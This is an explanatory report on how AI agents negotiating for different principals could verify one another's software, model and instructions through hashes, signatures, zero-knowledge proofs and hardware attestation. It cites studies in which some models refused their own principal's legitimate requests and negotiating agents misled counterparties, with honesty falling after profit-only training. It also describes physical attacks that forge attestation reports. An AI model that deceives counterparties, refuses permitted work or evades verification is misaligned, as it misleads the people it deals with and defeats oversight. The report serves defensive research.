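# What one AI agent could credibly prove to another about its own alignment

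## What proving alignment to another agent would involve

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks with little supervision for a person or organisation, called its principal. An agent is aligned to the extent that its goals and conduct match what its principal intends. Agents now also place orders, exchange data and bargain with the agents of other principals. Each has to decide how much to believe the other, and each has a motive to appear trustworthy whether or not it is. Research on what an agent could prove about itself to another draws on cryptography, secure hardware, game theory and the study of how AI models work internally.

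Suppose a manufacturer's agent is buying parts from a supplier's agent. The manufacturer will pay at most 50 dollars a part, the supplier will accept no less than 40, and neither side knows the other's limit. Any price in between leaves both better off. If the manufacturer's agent disclosed its limit, the supplier's agent could see that a deal was possible and work out which version of the part to offer. But it could also ask for 49.90 and take nearly all the gain. So the manufacturer's agent will disclose its limit only if it believes the supplier's agent won't misuse it. The supplier's agent is the prover, because it makes claims about itself, and the manufacturer's agent is the verifier, because it has to decide whether to believe them. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), an article in the payments trade press, describes agents that already negotiate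 supplier contracts.

### Loyalty to a principal and trustworthiness to the other side

A supplier's agent is aligned if it does what the supplier wants, but that doesn't mean the buyer can trust it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, covers the case where Claude negotiates for one person with an AI agent representing another. Claude should be courteous to the other agent if that agent is courteous too, but need not follow its instructions and may treat it with suspicion if it turns adversarial. Anthropic asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards a human on the other side of a negotiation, "but without representing their interests".

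Tests of loyalty measure only how well an agent serves its principal. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) built 75 scripted conversations in which a counterparty tries to get an agent to reveal its principal's secrets. In one, an agent selling a used car fails if it reveals that the owner would take 12,000 dollars. Of 13 models, nine failed in at most a fifth of the cases and three in more than half, mainly because those three refused their own principal's legitimate requests. (Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents of this kind.) Li and Shi score six kinds of failure, but lying to the counterparty is not one of them, so a buyer would learn nothing from a perfect result about whether a supplier's agent is honest with it.

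Loyalty can even conflict with honesty. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), pairs of agents bargained over goods such as a kilogram of rice, exchanging messages and price offers for up to six rounds. In some trials, one agent knew both sides' price limits. A language model with full information then rated the informed agent's truthfulness about its own limit, from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (open even against its own interest). All five off-the-shelf models scored between 1.01 and 1.26, where 1 means misleading but technically true.

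Their inside knowledge did not earn these agents a better price. Sellers that knew the buyer's ceiling took the smaller share of the gains, apparently because the uninformed buyers opened with tougher offers and the informed sellers conceded more. This suggests that the buyer in the example might lose little by talking. But when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, as an informed seller, with its own profit as the only reward, the price moved in its favour by 0.35 or 0.47 of the gap between the two limits, depending on the training algorithm. In the second case the average price ended above the buyer's ceiling, so the buyer lost money on average. Rated honesty fell by up to 0.72 points, although deception was not part of the reward. The result comes from one small model in a simulation, and the absolute honesty scores depend on the choice of judge. Still, a supplier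 that cares only about profit would consider the trained agent better aligned than the untrained one, although the buyer has more to fear from it.

Conversely, a supplier's agent that volunteered its price floor of 40 dollars would please the buyer but betray its principal. A claim that an agent is aligned must therefore specify with whom. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines trust as a delegator's degree of belief that another agent can carry out a task within its explicit constraints and implicit intent. That definition suits an agent that delegates to another, but the buyer's agent has delegated nothing, and the intent behind the supplier's agent is the supplier's. The buyer needs assurance that the disclosed ceiling will not raise the price, which is a narrower requirement than shared goals. A supplier may have good commercial reasons to offer that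 assurance and to want its agent to honor it.

### Seven claims inside one assurance

"Your ceiling is safe with me" bundles together several claims about the supplier's agent, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

1. *What software runs.* The agent is the program that the supplier says it is, and not a modified copy that forwards the ceiling to the sales department.
2. *Which model.* The program uses a particular language model with particular weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how the model responds.
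3. *Which instructions.* The system prompt, the standing instructions that the supplier gives the model before the conversation begins, does not tell it to find the buyer's limit and charge it.
4. *Which output came from it.* The quote of 46 dollars came from that model under those instructions, and no salesperson replaced it on the way.
5. *Which tests it passed.* Somebody ran the agent through negotiations with a disclosed ceiling and counted how often its price rose.
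6. *What it will do.* Once it has the ceiling, the agent will price as if it did not.
7. *What it values.* The agent would behave in this way even where no rule or check compelled it to.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, also separate the model (which a hash of its weights can identify) from the configured agent (the model plus its system prompt and tools), the running process, and the authority that a principal has delegated to it. Two deployments of the same weights count as the same model but may behave quite differently. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across companies, therefore requires that other parties can check both the model and the prompt in use. But even complete knowledge of what the supplier's agent is would not establish how it will behave, because the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input.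 Otsuka and colleagues likewise say that a credential verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee its behavior.

Proof of the wrong claim may be useless to the verifier. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller's agent and a buyer's agent that hold different estimates of what a product is worth to the buyer. Both can apply the same rule for splitting the gains fairly and still fail to trade, because each applies it to its own estimate. Evidence of the seller's high estimate can justify a high price, while evidence that the seller's agent follows a restrained pricing rule can rule out unauthorised overcharging. In this model, verification rescues the trade only when it covers the point in dispute. A buyer who worries about the supplier's instructions gains little from proof that the agent runs on a well-known AI model.

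### What makes evidence credible

Evidence is credible to the extent that a dishonest agent could not produce it as easily as an honest one. For this purpose an agent is dishonest if its claim about itself is false, whether the falsehood comes from its training, its owner or an intruder. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, makes the idea precise. For a piece of evidence $E$,

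$$\frac{P(\text{honest}\mid E)}{P(\text{dishonest}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{dishonest})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{honest})}{P(E\mid\text{dishonest})}.$$

If every supplier's agent, honest or not, says it will not misuse the ceiling, the last fraction is 1 and the buyer's agent learns nothing. If every honest agent has a certificate and one in twenty dishonest agents also obtains it, the fraction is 20. A buyer's agent that started with even odds that the supplier's agent is honest would then, on seeing the certificate, have odds of 20 to 1.

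Game theorists call an announcement cheap talk when it costs nothing, binds nobody and can't be checked. Cheap talk can carry information when both sides want the same thing, as when two agents settle on a file format, but their interests diverge over the price ceiling. The economist Michael Spence studied an alternative called signalling, in which the better-informed side conveys what it knows through something observable. His own research emphasised education as a signal, according to the Nobel Prize's page *A. Michael Spence*. The signal works if education costs the less productive worker more to acquire. Between AI agents, a dishonest agent may have to risk money, such as a deposit it expects to lose, or may need a computation so large that nobody can carry it out.

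A self-report is a statement an agent makes about itself with nothing else to support it. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) lists three further problems with self-reports produced by a language model. First, anyone who can insert text into the agent's input may be able to make it falsely claim compliance. Second, the model may answer differently when asked again, and it is unreliable on exact numerical checks. Third, a statement such as "I verified it" doesn't specify a precise rule or version that anyone could later hold the agent to.

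Producing better evidence takes resources, and the side that provides them doesn't always benefit. In Xie's model, sellers supply too little verification when they ignore the inspection costs it saves the buyer, and they can supply too much when it helps them get a higher price.

### The cryptographic tools

Much of the evidence that agents can exchange rests on a few standard tools.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, computed so that nobody can feasibly find another file with the same fingerprint. If the buyer's agent already holds a contract's hash and the supplier's agent sends a copy with "30 days" changed to "90 days", the copy's hash will be completely different, so the buyer's agent can detect the change without comparing the documents line by line.

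A digital signature is a code showing that the holder of a particular secret key approved a particular message. The supplier might sign the statement "This agent may quote prices for us until 31 December". Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody alters the date. The buyer's agent still has to know that the public key belongs to the supplier. A third party, such as a trade registry, can confirm this in a signed statement called a certificate. If the buyer's agent doesn't know the registry's key either, an authority whose key it already holds can vouch for the registry in a second certificate. A careless issuer anywhere in this certificate chain makes the whole chain less reliable.

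It is easy to read too much into hashes and signatures. In *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, a working paper on what records of agents' actions can establish, Brömme (2026) points out that hashing content does not make it true and that a signature does not show that the signer had authority to sign.

A hash commitment is a published hash that fixes a piece of data so that nobody can swap it later. Suppose three suppliers' agents bid for one order. Each adds a long random number to its price and publishes the hash of the two together. The random number prevents rivals from hashing every plausible price in advance and looking for a match. After the deadline, each agent reveals its price and random number, and everyone recomputes the hashes to confirm that no bidder changed its price after seeing the others. A hash commitment fixes only data, whereas a binding commitment is an arrangement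 that ties an agent's future action to a rule it can no longer change.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement; a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of passing off a false one; and the verifier learns nothing beyond the statement's truth. Gopalakrishna built a working case in which a trading agent proves to a risk-control agent that a client's order is within a limit $L$ without disclosing the amount $v$. The trading agent first commits to the amount by publishing

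$$C=vG+rH,$$

where $G$ and $H$ are fixed public elements of a mathematical group and $r$ is a random number that hides $v$. Commitments of this kind can be added and subtracted, so the verifier can compute a commitment to the difference $L-v$ without knowing $v$. The trading agent then proves that this hidden difference is at least 0 and less than $2^{32}$. Had the order exceeded the limit, the difference would be negative, and in the group's arithmetic, which wraps around like a clock, a small negative number becomes an enormous positive one far outside that range. On one ordinary virtual processor the proof took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 to check, and it occupied 608 bytes.

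The risk-control agent never receives the amount and so cannot misuse it, which removes part of the need for trust. But the proof covers only the committed number, so a trading agent that committed to a false amount could still produce a valid proof about it. Gopalakrishna's remedy ties the proof to a report from secure hardware that identifies which program read the amount. So far, it has run only with a mock version of the authority that would vouch for the hardware.

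### Six bases of trust

Cryptography is one of several grounds an agent might have for relying on another. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, sort the grounds used in current designs into six types. The table applies each type to the supplier's agent and gives the main weaknesses Hu and Rong identify.

| Basis | In the example | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | The agent presents a signed credential, usually from a third party such as an auditor | Issuers can be careless or compromised; a credential can outlast the good behaviour |
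| Claim | The agent describes itself in a public profile | Nobody has checked the description |
| Proof | Signatures, hardware reports or zero-knowledge proofs show what the agent did or what state it is in | Costly; works only for properties precise enough to check |
| Stake | The supplier posts a deposit that it forfeits if the agent misuses the ceiling | Somebody has to detect the misuse; a large enough gain outweighs the deposit |
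| Reputation | Earlier buyers have rated the agent | Ratings lag behind conduct; fake identities and collusion distort them |
| Constraint | Technical limits stop the agent from storing or forwarding the ceiling | Limits can fail, and they stand in for trust without measuring it |

Briefs help most at first contact. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) presents a prototype in which agents exchange third-party credentials at the start of a conversation. The prototype worked, but it showed limitations when an agent's language model alone controlled the security steps. Stake is hard to apply to the price ceiling because a deposit deters only misconduct that somebody can establish. A buyer who receives a quote of 49.90 cannot tell from the price alone whether the supplier's agent used the disclosed ceiling or would have asked for that much anyway.

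Hu and Rong also examined the protocols that agents used or were about to use in November 2025. Google's Agent2Agent protocol relied largely on the claims an agent makes about itself in an "AgentCard", together with the access controls of the companies involved. In the Agent Payments Protocol, from Google, PayPal and others, a signed mandate proves that a user authorised a purchase, but not that the agent reasoned correctly in making it. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, offered registries for identity, reputation and validation, which counterparties could demand or ignore. Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough and recommend proof and stake for actions with serious consequences. Their comparison is conceptual and includes no experiments.

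They also state the limits of the strongest basis plainly: "proofs guarantee integrity, not alignment." The supplier's agent could prove beyond doubt that it runs exactly the instructions its principal wrote, but those instructions could be to charge every buyer the most it will pay. The proof helps the buyer's agent to the extent that the buyer's agent can read and judge what the supplier's agent is running, which is feasible for a page of instructions but far harder for billions of weights.

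## How remote attestation proves what software is running

The buyer's agent sees only the messages that the supplier's agent sends. A digital signature shows which key signed them, but a modified copy of the agent with the same key can produce equally valid signatures. A signed log of the agent's actions has the same weakness, as Sokolov (2026) points out in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, because every entry comes from the software whose integrity is in doubt. Remote attestation takes its evidence from the hardware running the agent. A processor made by another company records which software it loaded and signs a report that the buyer's agent can check remotely.

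The report comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a computer that the machine's own operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory, so the operating system outside it can read only scrambled data. Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX had little memory and needed purpose-built programs. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes their replacement for general use, the confidential virtual machine, which places a whole simulated computer, with its own operating system, inside the TEE. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP work this way, and an ordinary AI agent can run in either.

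### One attestation, step by step

Suppose the supplier agrees to run its agent in a confidential virtual machine, and the buyer's agent will disclose its 50-dollar ceiling only to a program it recognises. First, an auditor both sides accept reads the program's source code and confirms that it uses a disclosed ceiling to choose which version of the part to offer, never to set the price. The auditor then builds the program and publishes its hash as the reference value.

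1. *The TEE starts and the hardware measures it.* The hardware hashes the software as it loads. This hash is the measurement.
2. *The buyer's agent sends a nonce,* a random number that it has never used before.
3. *The chip signs.* The software in the TEE creates a new pair of encryption keys and passes the hash of the public one to the processor. The processor signs this hash together with the measurement and the nonce.
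4. *The buyer's agent checks the report.* Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists three checks: the signature is valid under the chip maker's certificate chain, the measurement matches a trusted reference, and the nonce is fresh.
5. *The buyer's agent sends its ceiling,* encrypted with the public key from the report. Only the measured software holds the matching secret key.

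In symbols, the report is

$$R=\mathrm{Sign}_{k}\big(m,\;n,\;H(pk)\big),$$

where $k$ is the chip's secret signing key, $m$ the measurement, $n$ the nonce and $H(pk)$ the hash of the new public key.

Each part of the report prevents a different deception. If the buyer's agent didn't check the certificate chain, the supplier could sign the report with a key it made itself. If the buyer's agent sent no nonce, the supplier could record a report from an honest program and replay it after swapping the program. And if the report left out the public key, an honest copy of the agent could answer challenges on one machine while a different program bargained.

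The measurement usually covers several pieces of software, because a computer starts in stages and each stage measures the next before handing over to it. Many systems keep the running total in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or its software equivalent. When a component with hash $c_i$ loads, the TPM updates its register by

$$m_i=H(m_{i-1}\,\|\,c_i),$$

where $\|$ means "followed by". Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so altering a component or changing the loading order produces a different final hash.

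Sokolov ran a small test of such a protocol on an emulated TPM. The correct configuration with a fresh nonce passed. When Sokolov changed the value representing the AI model, the signature was still valid, but the measurement no longer matched the reference. An old report failed against a new nonce, and so did a forged record of the agent's actions attached to a genuine report. Because the chip was emulated, the test doesn't show how well real hardware protects its keys.

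Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes the same sequence on real hardware, in a system that lets a local computer chat privately with a cloud model. Before sending any text, the local computer requests reports from the server's AMD processor and its NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor (GPU) used to run large AI models. It also checks the server's software against a measurement that Hazy Research published in advance.

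### The roles in the internet standard

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides a common vocabulary for these exchanges. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued it as RFC 9334, an informational document that sets no binding standard. It defines roles that any combination of machines and companies can fill.

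| RATS role | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The supplier's machine |
| Relying Party | Decides whether to deal with the attester | The buyer's agent |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues a result | The buyer's agent itself, or a service it trusts |
| Endorser | Vouches that the hardware can measure and sign securely | The chip maker |
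| Reference Value Provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | The auditor |

In RATS, "verifier" has a narrower meaning than in the rest of this subject and refers only to the party that appraises the evidence. The agent deciding whether to believe the other is the relying party, and it may leave the appraisal to a specialist service. For example, Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes an AI product that uses Intel's Trust Authority for appraisal.

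Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to arrange this. In the background-check model, the buyer's agent receives the raw evidence and forwards it to the appraisal service. In the passport model, the supplier's machine sends its evidence to the service, obtains a signed result and shows it to any number of buyers. A passport saves work when one agent deals with hundreds of others, but a buyer's agent then needs another way to check that the result is recent. IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (draft, May 2026) gives two options. The relying party, here the buyer's agent, can create the nonce and pass it to the appraisal service, or the service can copy the nonce from the evidence into its result so that the relying party can check it.

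Attestation can also expose the attester to attack, because an attacker who reads a report identifying an outdated program learns which known flaws to try. The supplier might therefore want proof of what the buyer's agent is running before sending any evidence of its own. Birkholz and colleagues allow for attestation in both directions, but note that one side's evidence must then be safe to show to a stranger, because otherwise neither side could go first.

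### Inside and outside the measured boundary

A measurement covers only what the hardware or the previous stage hashed. In the example, this would normally include the virtual machine's firmware, its operating system and the agent program. Several things that shape the agent's behavior can go unmeasured.

An agent's behavior can depend on things the attestation report doesn't cover, such as its tools. If the supplier's agent looks up prices in the company's sales database, the report identifies the program that sent the query but doesn't verify the database's answer. The report may not cover the language model either. Many agents are fairly small programs that send each message to a model on another company's servers, and a report about the small program doesn't show which model produced the reply. Memory that the agent saved from earlier negotiations also influences it, as does anything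 it loads after the measurement.

Later loading matters especially for AI because a model's weights can be loaded after the measurement is taken. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design for running models inside TEEs, the measured program is a generic loader. It starts, proves its identity, and only then receives the key that decrypts the model's weights. The same loader can run many models, so its measurement would be the same whether the model negotiates fairly or exploits the other party. To establish which model is in use, the system must hash the weights and include that hash in the report. Sokolov notes that not all deployments do this today.

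The measurement can mistakenly omit even data loaded at startup. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a security firm's audit of a system that Meta built to process WhatsApp messages with AI. The auditors found that the measurement left out some configuration data supplied by the host computer. An operator controlling the host could have extracted users' messages or encryption keys while the attestation report still verified. Meta fixed this by having the system check signatures on that data at startup.

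A matching hash for the software inside the boundary is informative only to the extent that the buyer knows what that software does. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the parties have to read the source code and also know that the running program was built from it, because whoever compiled the program could have added a function that leaks data. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the source gets exactly the same file and can compare hashes. The supplier may object to sharing its source code because it contains its pricing rules. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* suggests that the parties to such a deployment can often agree on signed builds, permitted network connections and logging rules without reading all of each other's code, and can bring in an outside auditor where the stakes are higher.

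Attestation will also certify a program that does harm. NVIDIA says its technology does not prevent vulnerable code inside the protected machine or "payload logging by the application itself". If the supplier's program writes every buyer's ceiling to a log that the sales department reads, the report will still identify that program correctly. Attestation also can't stop a supplier from running a second, unattested program elsewhere to analyse whatever its agent sends out.

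### What changes after launch

A fresh nonce shows that the chip signed the measurement recently, but the measurement itself may be a hash the chip computed when the machine started three weeks ago. Birkholz and colleagues add that the machine's state can change immediately after it produces the evidence, so a verifier can only limit the evidence's age to what it is willing to accept.

In practice the gap can be long. On NVIDIA's platform, attestation typically happens once, at startup, so it adds no delay to individual requests. The launch measurement stays the same if an intruder later takes over the running program through a bug. It also stays the same if a message causes the language model to ignore its instructions, because the message changes the agent's behaviour but not its code.

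Designers can reduce the gap by limiting what may change. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a strict version of this for the servers that handle the harder AI requests from Apple's phones and computers. The servers run only code that Apple signed in advance, accept no additional code while running, and have no remote login that an administrator could use to intervene. Limiting changes is harder for an AI agent, which has to take in new text and call outside tools to do its job. Omega, a research platform for agents, therefore adds checks during each task.

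### Reaching large models and agents

A large model does most of its computation on GPUs, which are separate from the main processor. A TEE on the main processor alone would leave the model's weights and the buyer's messages exposed as they passed through the GPU. NVIDIA's H100 and some later chips have a confidential mode. In this mode, the GPU proves its identity and firmware version to the TEE, and the two establish session keys and encrypt everything that passes between them. NVIDIA also runs a service that checks the evidence from both devices together.

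Not all other makers' chips offer this. Google's TPUs, its in-house AI chips, did not support confidential computing as of an October 2025 workshop, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the accelerator as a single device in their design and leave the fast links between AI chips out of scope. A model too large for one chip depends on those links, so a verifier would need separate evidence that they are secure.

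*Confidential Inference Systems* proposes a design for three parties that don't trust one another: the owner of the model, the user who sends data, and the company that runs the computers. The model's owner encrypts the weights and gives the key to a management service, which releases it only to a program that presents the right attestation report. The user can require the same report before sending private text. A buyer's agent could likewise reveal its price ceiling only to one known program. The paper doesn't describe a working deployment.

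In the example, the auditor solved the problem of where a verifier gets its reference values. Apple's widely used system addresses it with a public log. Apple publishes the measurement of every software release in the log and can't remove an entry unnoticed. A user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose measurements appear there. If its hardware works as described, Apple therefore can't give one user's requests to a special version of the software without leaving a trace in the log. Apple also promises to publish the software itself within 90 days, usually as compiled programs rather than source code, so that researchers can look for flaws. Google has a comparable service called Private AI Compute, but *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open design for serving language models from ordinary TEEs, criticises it as difficult to verify.

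Public inspection finds bugs, including in software that attests correctly. In July 2026, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* reported a flaw in Private Cloud Compute, for which its researcher received a $150,000 bounty. Until Apple fixed the flaw, a server running the faulty release would have passed every check against the log.

The servers that Apple first described used only its own chips. Stan (2026) reports in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* that the new version of Siri uses a custom Google Gemini model and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Anyone who relies on attestation for that service presumably has to trust NVIDIA's hardware as well as Apple's.

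#### Omega

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, the system that comes closest to what the two trading agents need. Omega runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine, connected to a confidential GPU, and is designed to keep the agents isolated from one another. At the start, the user sends a nonce. Omega returns a report, signed by the AMD processor, that contains the nonce, the hash of the GPU's own report, and the hash of a new public key. Including the hash of the GPU's report ties the two devices to a single exchange.

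When a user submits a task, Omega measures the agent's code, the model and any add-on weights, unless it has already measured them. When the task ends, it measures the user's input, the rules in force and the result, and signs a record that links all these measurements. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation, because each new record covers only what has changed and reuses earlier measurements for the rest. They used an automated proof tool to verify that if a user accepts such a record, a genuine Omega system computed the result. The proof assumes that the attestation hardware works.

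Omega also restricts what agents do. A component that the agent can't tamper with intercepts its calls to tools and other agents, and blocks any that break the declared rules. A rule could allow the supplier's agent to contact the parts catalogue but not the sales department. This limits how the ceiling could leave the machine, but it doesn't show whether the agent took the ceiling into account when it chose a price.

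The first attestation is slow. It took about 25 seconds in total, with 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. After that, attesting a task's input and output took about 0.2 seconds. That delay would hardly affect a contract negotiation, and a system can store and reuse most of the results.

Bodea and colleagues timed Omega by having agents perform tasks on copies of real websites, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Per turn, Omega was 5 to 20 per cent faster than giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine. It was on average 7 per cent slower than ordinary virtual machines and 36 per cent slower than containers, a lighter way of separating programs that many companies use. Bodea and colleagues nonetheless write in their introduction that Omega matches the performance of non-confidential systems. The timings exclude the work of computing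 measurements, and the prototype ran without the hardware barriers between agents or the measured startup on which the design relies. From a separate test, they estimate that the barriers would add at most 0.03 per cent. The timings are therefore a plausible estimate for the complete system, which nobody has yet timed.

### Whom the verifier has to trust

Attestation lets the buyer's agent rely less on the supplier by relying more on others, such as Intel and AMD. Sokolov describes this as moving the need for trust rather than removing it. The change often helps the buyer, because Intel and AMD have no stake in the price of the supplier's parts.

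The buyer's agent must trust the chip maker, because a valid signature proves nothing if the chip measures the software incorrectly or someone else obtains its signing key. It must also trust the maker of any GPU the system uses, the people who wrote, built and reviewed the measured software, and whoever published the reference value. If the agent uses an appraisal service, it must trust that too, because a dishonest or compromised service could approve anything. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add risks common to the whole technology, such as tampering with equipment before delivery, or a breakthrough that breaks one of the cryptographic methods. They also warn that if a program turns out to have a security flaw, the services that release secrets to it must stop doing so, or an attacker can run the old version and obtain those secrets.

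NVIDIA points out that the company that runs the machine can still switch it off, block its network connection or refuse to start the program. Attestation therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep responding throughout a negotiation.

Courts and governments can compel some of these parties to cooperate. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay whose author works at the blockchain company Ritual, discusses US national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The author suspects that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the chips they sell and could have to hand them over, but calls this speculative. The danger is remote for two companies haggling over parts, but it would matter more to agents acting for rival governments.

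### When the prover's principal owns the machine

In the cases so far, the supplier has had only the limited access of someone who rents a server. If the server is in the supplier's own building, the supplier can also open the case. In autumn 2025, research groups showed how much difference this physical access makes.

Researchers disclosed the WireTap attack on 30 September. It required physical access to a server with Intel's SGX, less than 1,000 dollars of equipment and under 45 minutes. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, it yielded a signing key an attacker could use to forge reports that pass Intel's own verification software. The researchers used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data private, and received the secret seed that the network shares among its members. They also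 demonstrated the attack against three other blockchain networks, and recommended that such networks require further permission before accepting a newcomer as a trusted member.

WireTap affected machines with an older type of memory. A month later, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the result in *TEE.fail* to current servers, including those with Intel's TDX. They needed physical access, control of the server's operating system and, again, less than 1,000 dollars of equipment, some of it second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost at around 170,000 dollars. With the keys they extracted, they could sign any report they liked, and Intel's verification gave those reports its highest trust level. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation while the workload ran outside any TEE, and could present a GPU report from a different computer as their own. On AMD's newest processors, they extracted signing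 keys from a program running inside a confidential virtual machine.

The supplier might well find this worth the money. On an order of 1,000 parts, raising the price from 46 dollars to 49.90 brings in 3,900 dollars, about four times the cost of the equipment. The supplier could also use the equipment and the stolen key again with other buyers. A report from a machine that the supplier owns is therefore weak evidence, because a dishonest supplier with the necessary skill can produce one almost as easily as an honest supplier can. The buyer's agent can't tell the two apart by checking more carefully, since every signature is genuine.

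Intel and AMD treat physical attacks of this kind as outside what their TEEs protect against, and NVIDIA lists physical attack among the things its technology doesn't stop, so the chip makers don't regard this as a defect they have to fix. Omega's design excludes physical attacks too. Makers can often repair a software flaw with an update, after which new reports show the repaired version. But Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change the memory encryption of current processors, and AMD plans no firmware update. Chuang and colleagues expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

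### Replies to physical attacks

The obvious defence is to put the machine where the supplier can't touch it. Large cloud companies guard their data centres with biometric locks, cameras and armed staff, so a supplier that rents a server there would need an accomplice inside to tamper with it. But the buyer's agent must then confirm where the machine is, and an ordinary attestation report shows only that the chip is genuine and what software is on it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compares how the main hosts handled this in 2026.

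| Host | Signed evidence of who holds the machine | What remains doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nitro) | Yes, within the attestation itself | No hardware memory encryption, so no defence against an Amazon insider with physical access |
| Microsoft Azure | Yes, through a separate certificate chain | Outsiders can't match Microsoft's running software to its published source code |
| Google Cloud, confidential virtual machines | No | Google's published firmware also runs on a private machine, where it produces a report that looks the same |
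| Smaller hosts such as OVH | No | The report looks like one from an attacker's own machine |

Google signs evidence for Confidential Space, a more restricted service. It was also reportedly working on a way to tie its virtual machines to its data centres.

Intel has proposed a more general solution called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the operator of a machine signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. In the example, the signature would have to come from an independent hosting company. A supplier could truthfully sign for the server in its own building, but that would only confirm the buyer's worry. The specification exists, but Intel had not yet released the tools for it when the essay appeared, and AMD had announced nothing equivalent. Proof of Cloud, a scheme from several blockchain projects, sends people to confirm that specific hardware is in a particular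 provider's hands. The operator doesn't have to sign anything, but someone has to check every processor individually. Chuang and colleagues also mention a stricter measure, which is to accept only processors on an approved list of those known to be in secure places.

Birkholz and colleagues anticipated the principle behind such lists. They observed that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may want to trust specific devices instead of everything a manufacturer has made. The blockchain networks have moved in this direction, and every one that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already controlled who could run its machines or began to do so.

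Apple is unusual in designing its system to resist physical attackers. It photographs the components of each server at high resolution before sealing it, checks the server again on arrival in the data centre, and has an outside observer monitor the process. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of its controls over server setup. In case an attack succeeds, Apple routes requests so that nobody can steer a chosen user's data to a compromised machine. These measures depend on a large organisation with its own supply chain, and a parts supplier could not easily copy them.

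A longer-term answer would be a chip whose keys nobody could extract, even with physical access to it. The Trustless TEE Initiative supports research on such hardware, including chips that regenerate their keys from tiny physical variations in their silicon. Probing a chip tends to destroy these variations. Work on the signing component alone is a four-year programme.

The supplier could also run its agent on several hosts with hardware from different makers, so that breaking one maker's hardware would not compromise them all. The buyer could then check that the agreed pricing program produced the quote of 46 dollars by having every host run the program on the same inputs. If the program always gives the same output for the same inputs, one uncompromised host is enough to expose a false answer. But extra hosts make the ceiling harder to keep secret, because each machine that receives it could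 leak it. Cryptographic methods can split a secret so that no single machine ever holds all of it, but they are considerably slower and add considerable network traffic.

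## How hashes and signatures identify a model and its instructions

A report from secure hardware can include a hash of the model's weights, written as a string of 64 letters and digits. If a supplier's machine sends such a report, the buyer's agent can compare the hash with that of a model it knows. If the two match, the supplier's machine has loaded that exact file. If they differ, the buyer's agent learns only that the file is different, not how different, because similar files don't have similar hashes.

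The hash also doesn't show how a model behaves. The hash of a model trained to overcharge looks as random as the hash of an honest one. Somebody has to run the model to find out how it behaves, and even then tests may miss some of its behaviour.

Without the hardware report, the hash would be very weak evidence of which model the supplier is running. Anyone can look up the hash of a well-known public model, so the supplier could send that hash while running a different model. Something has to link the hash to the machine, as attestation does, or to the agent's replies, as verifiable inference does.

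### Who knows the model behind the hash

When a developer publishes a model's weights, as Alibaba does with many of its Qwen models, anyone can download the file, compute its hash and test the model in practice negotiations. The buyer, or a testing firm it trusts, can then link the hash to what it saw the model do in those tests.

When a developer keeps a model's weights secret, outsiders can't hash the file and must rely on the developer's word. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026), a proposal to the IETF, uses an identifier for this case. An agent running on a proprietary model through a cloud service names the model, and the verifier matches the name against an endorsement from the provider. The buyer's agent still needs to know what the named model is like. The usual source is a model card, in which the developer describes the training data,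 intended uses and test results. But Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model card offers no cryptographic guarantee that a deployed model is the one described.

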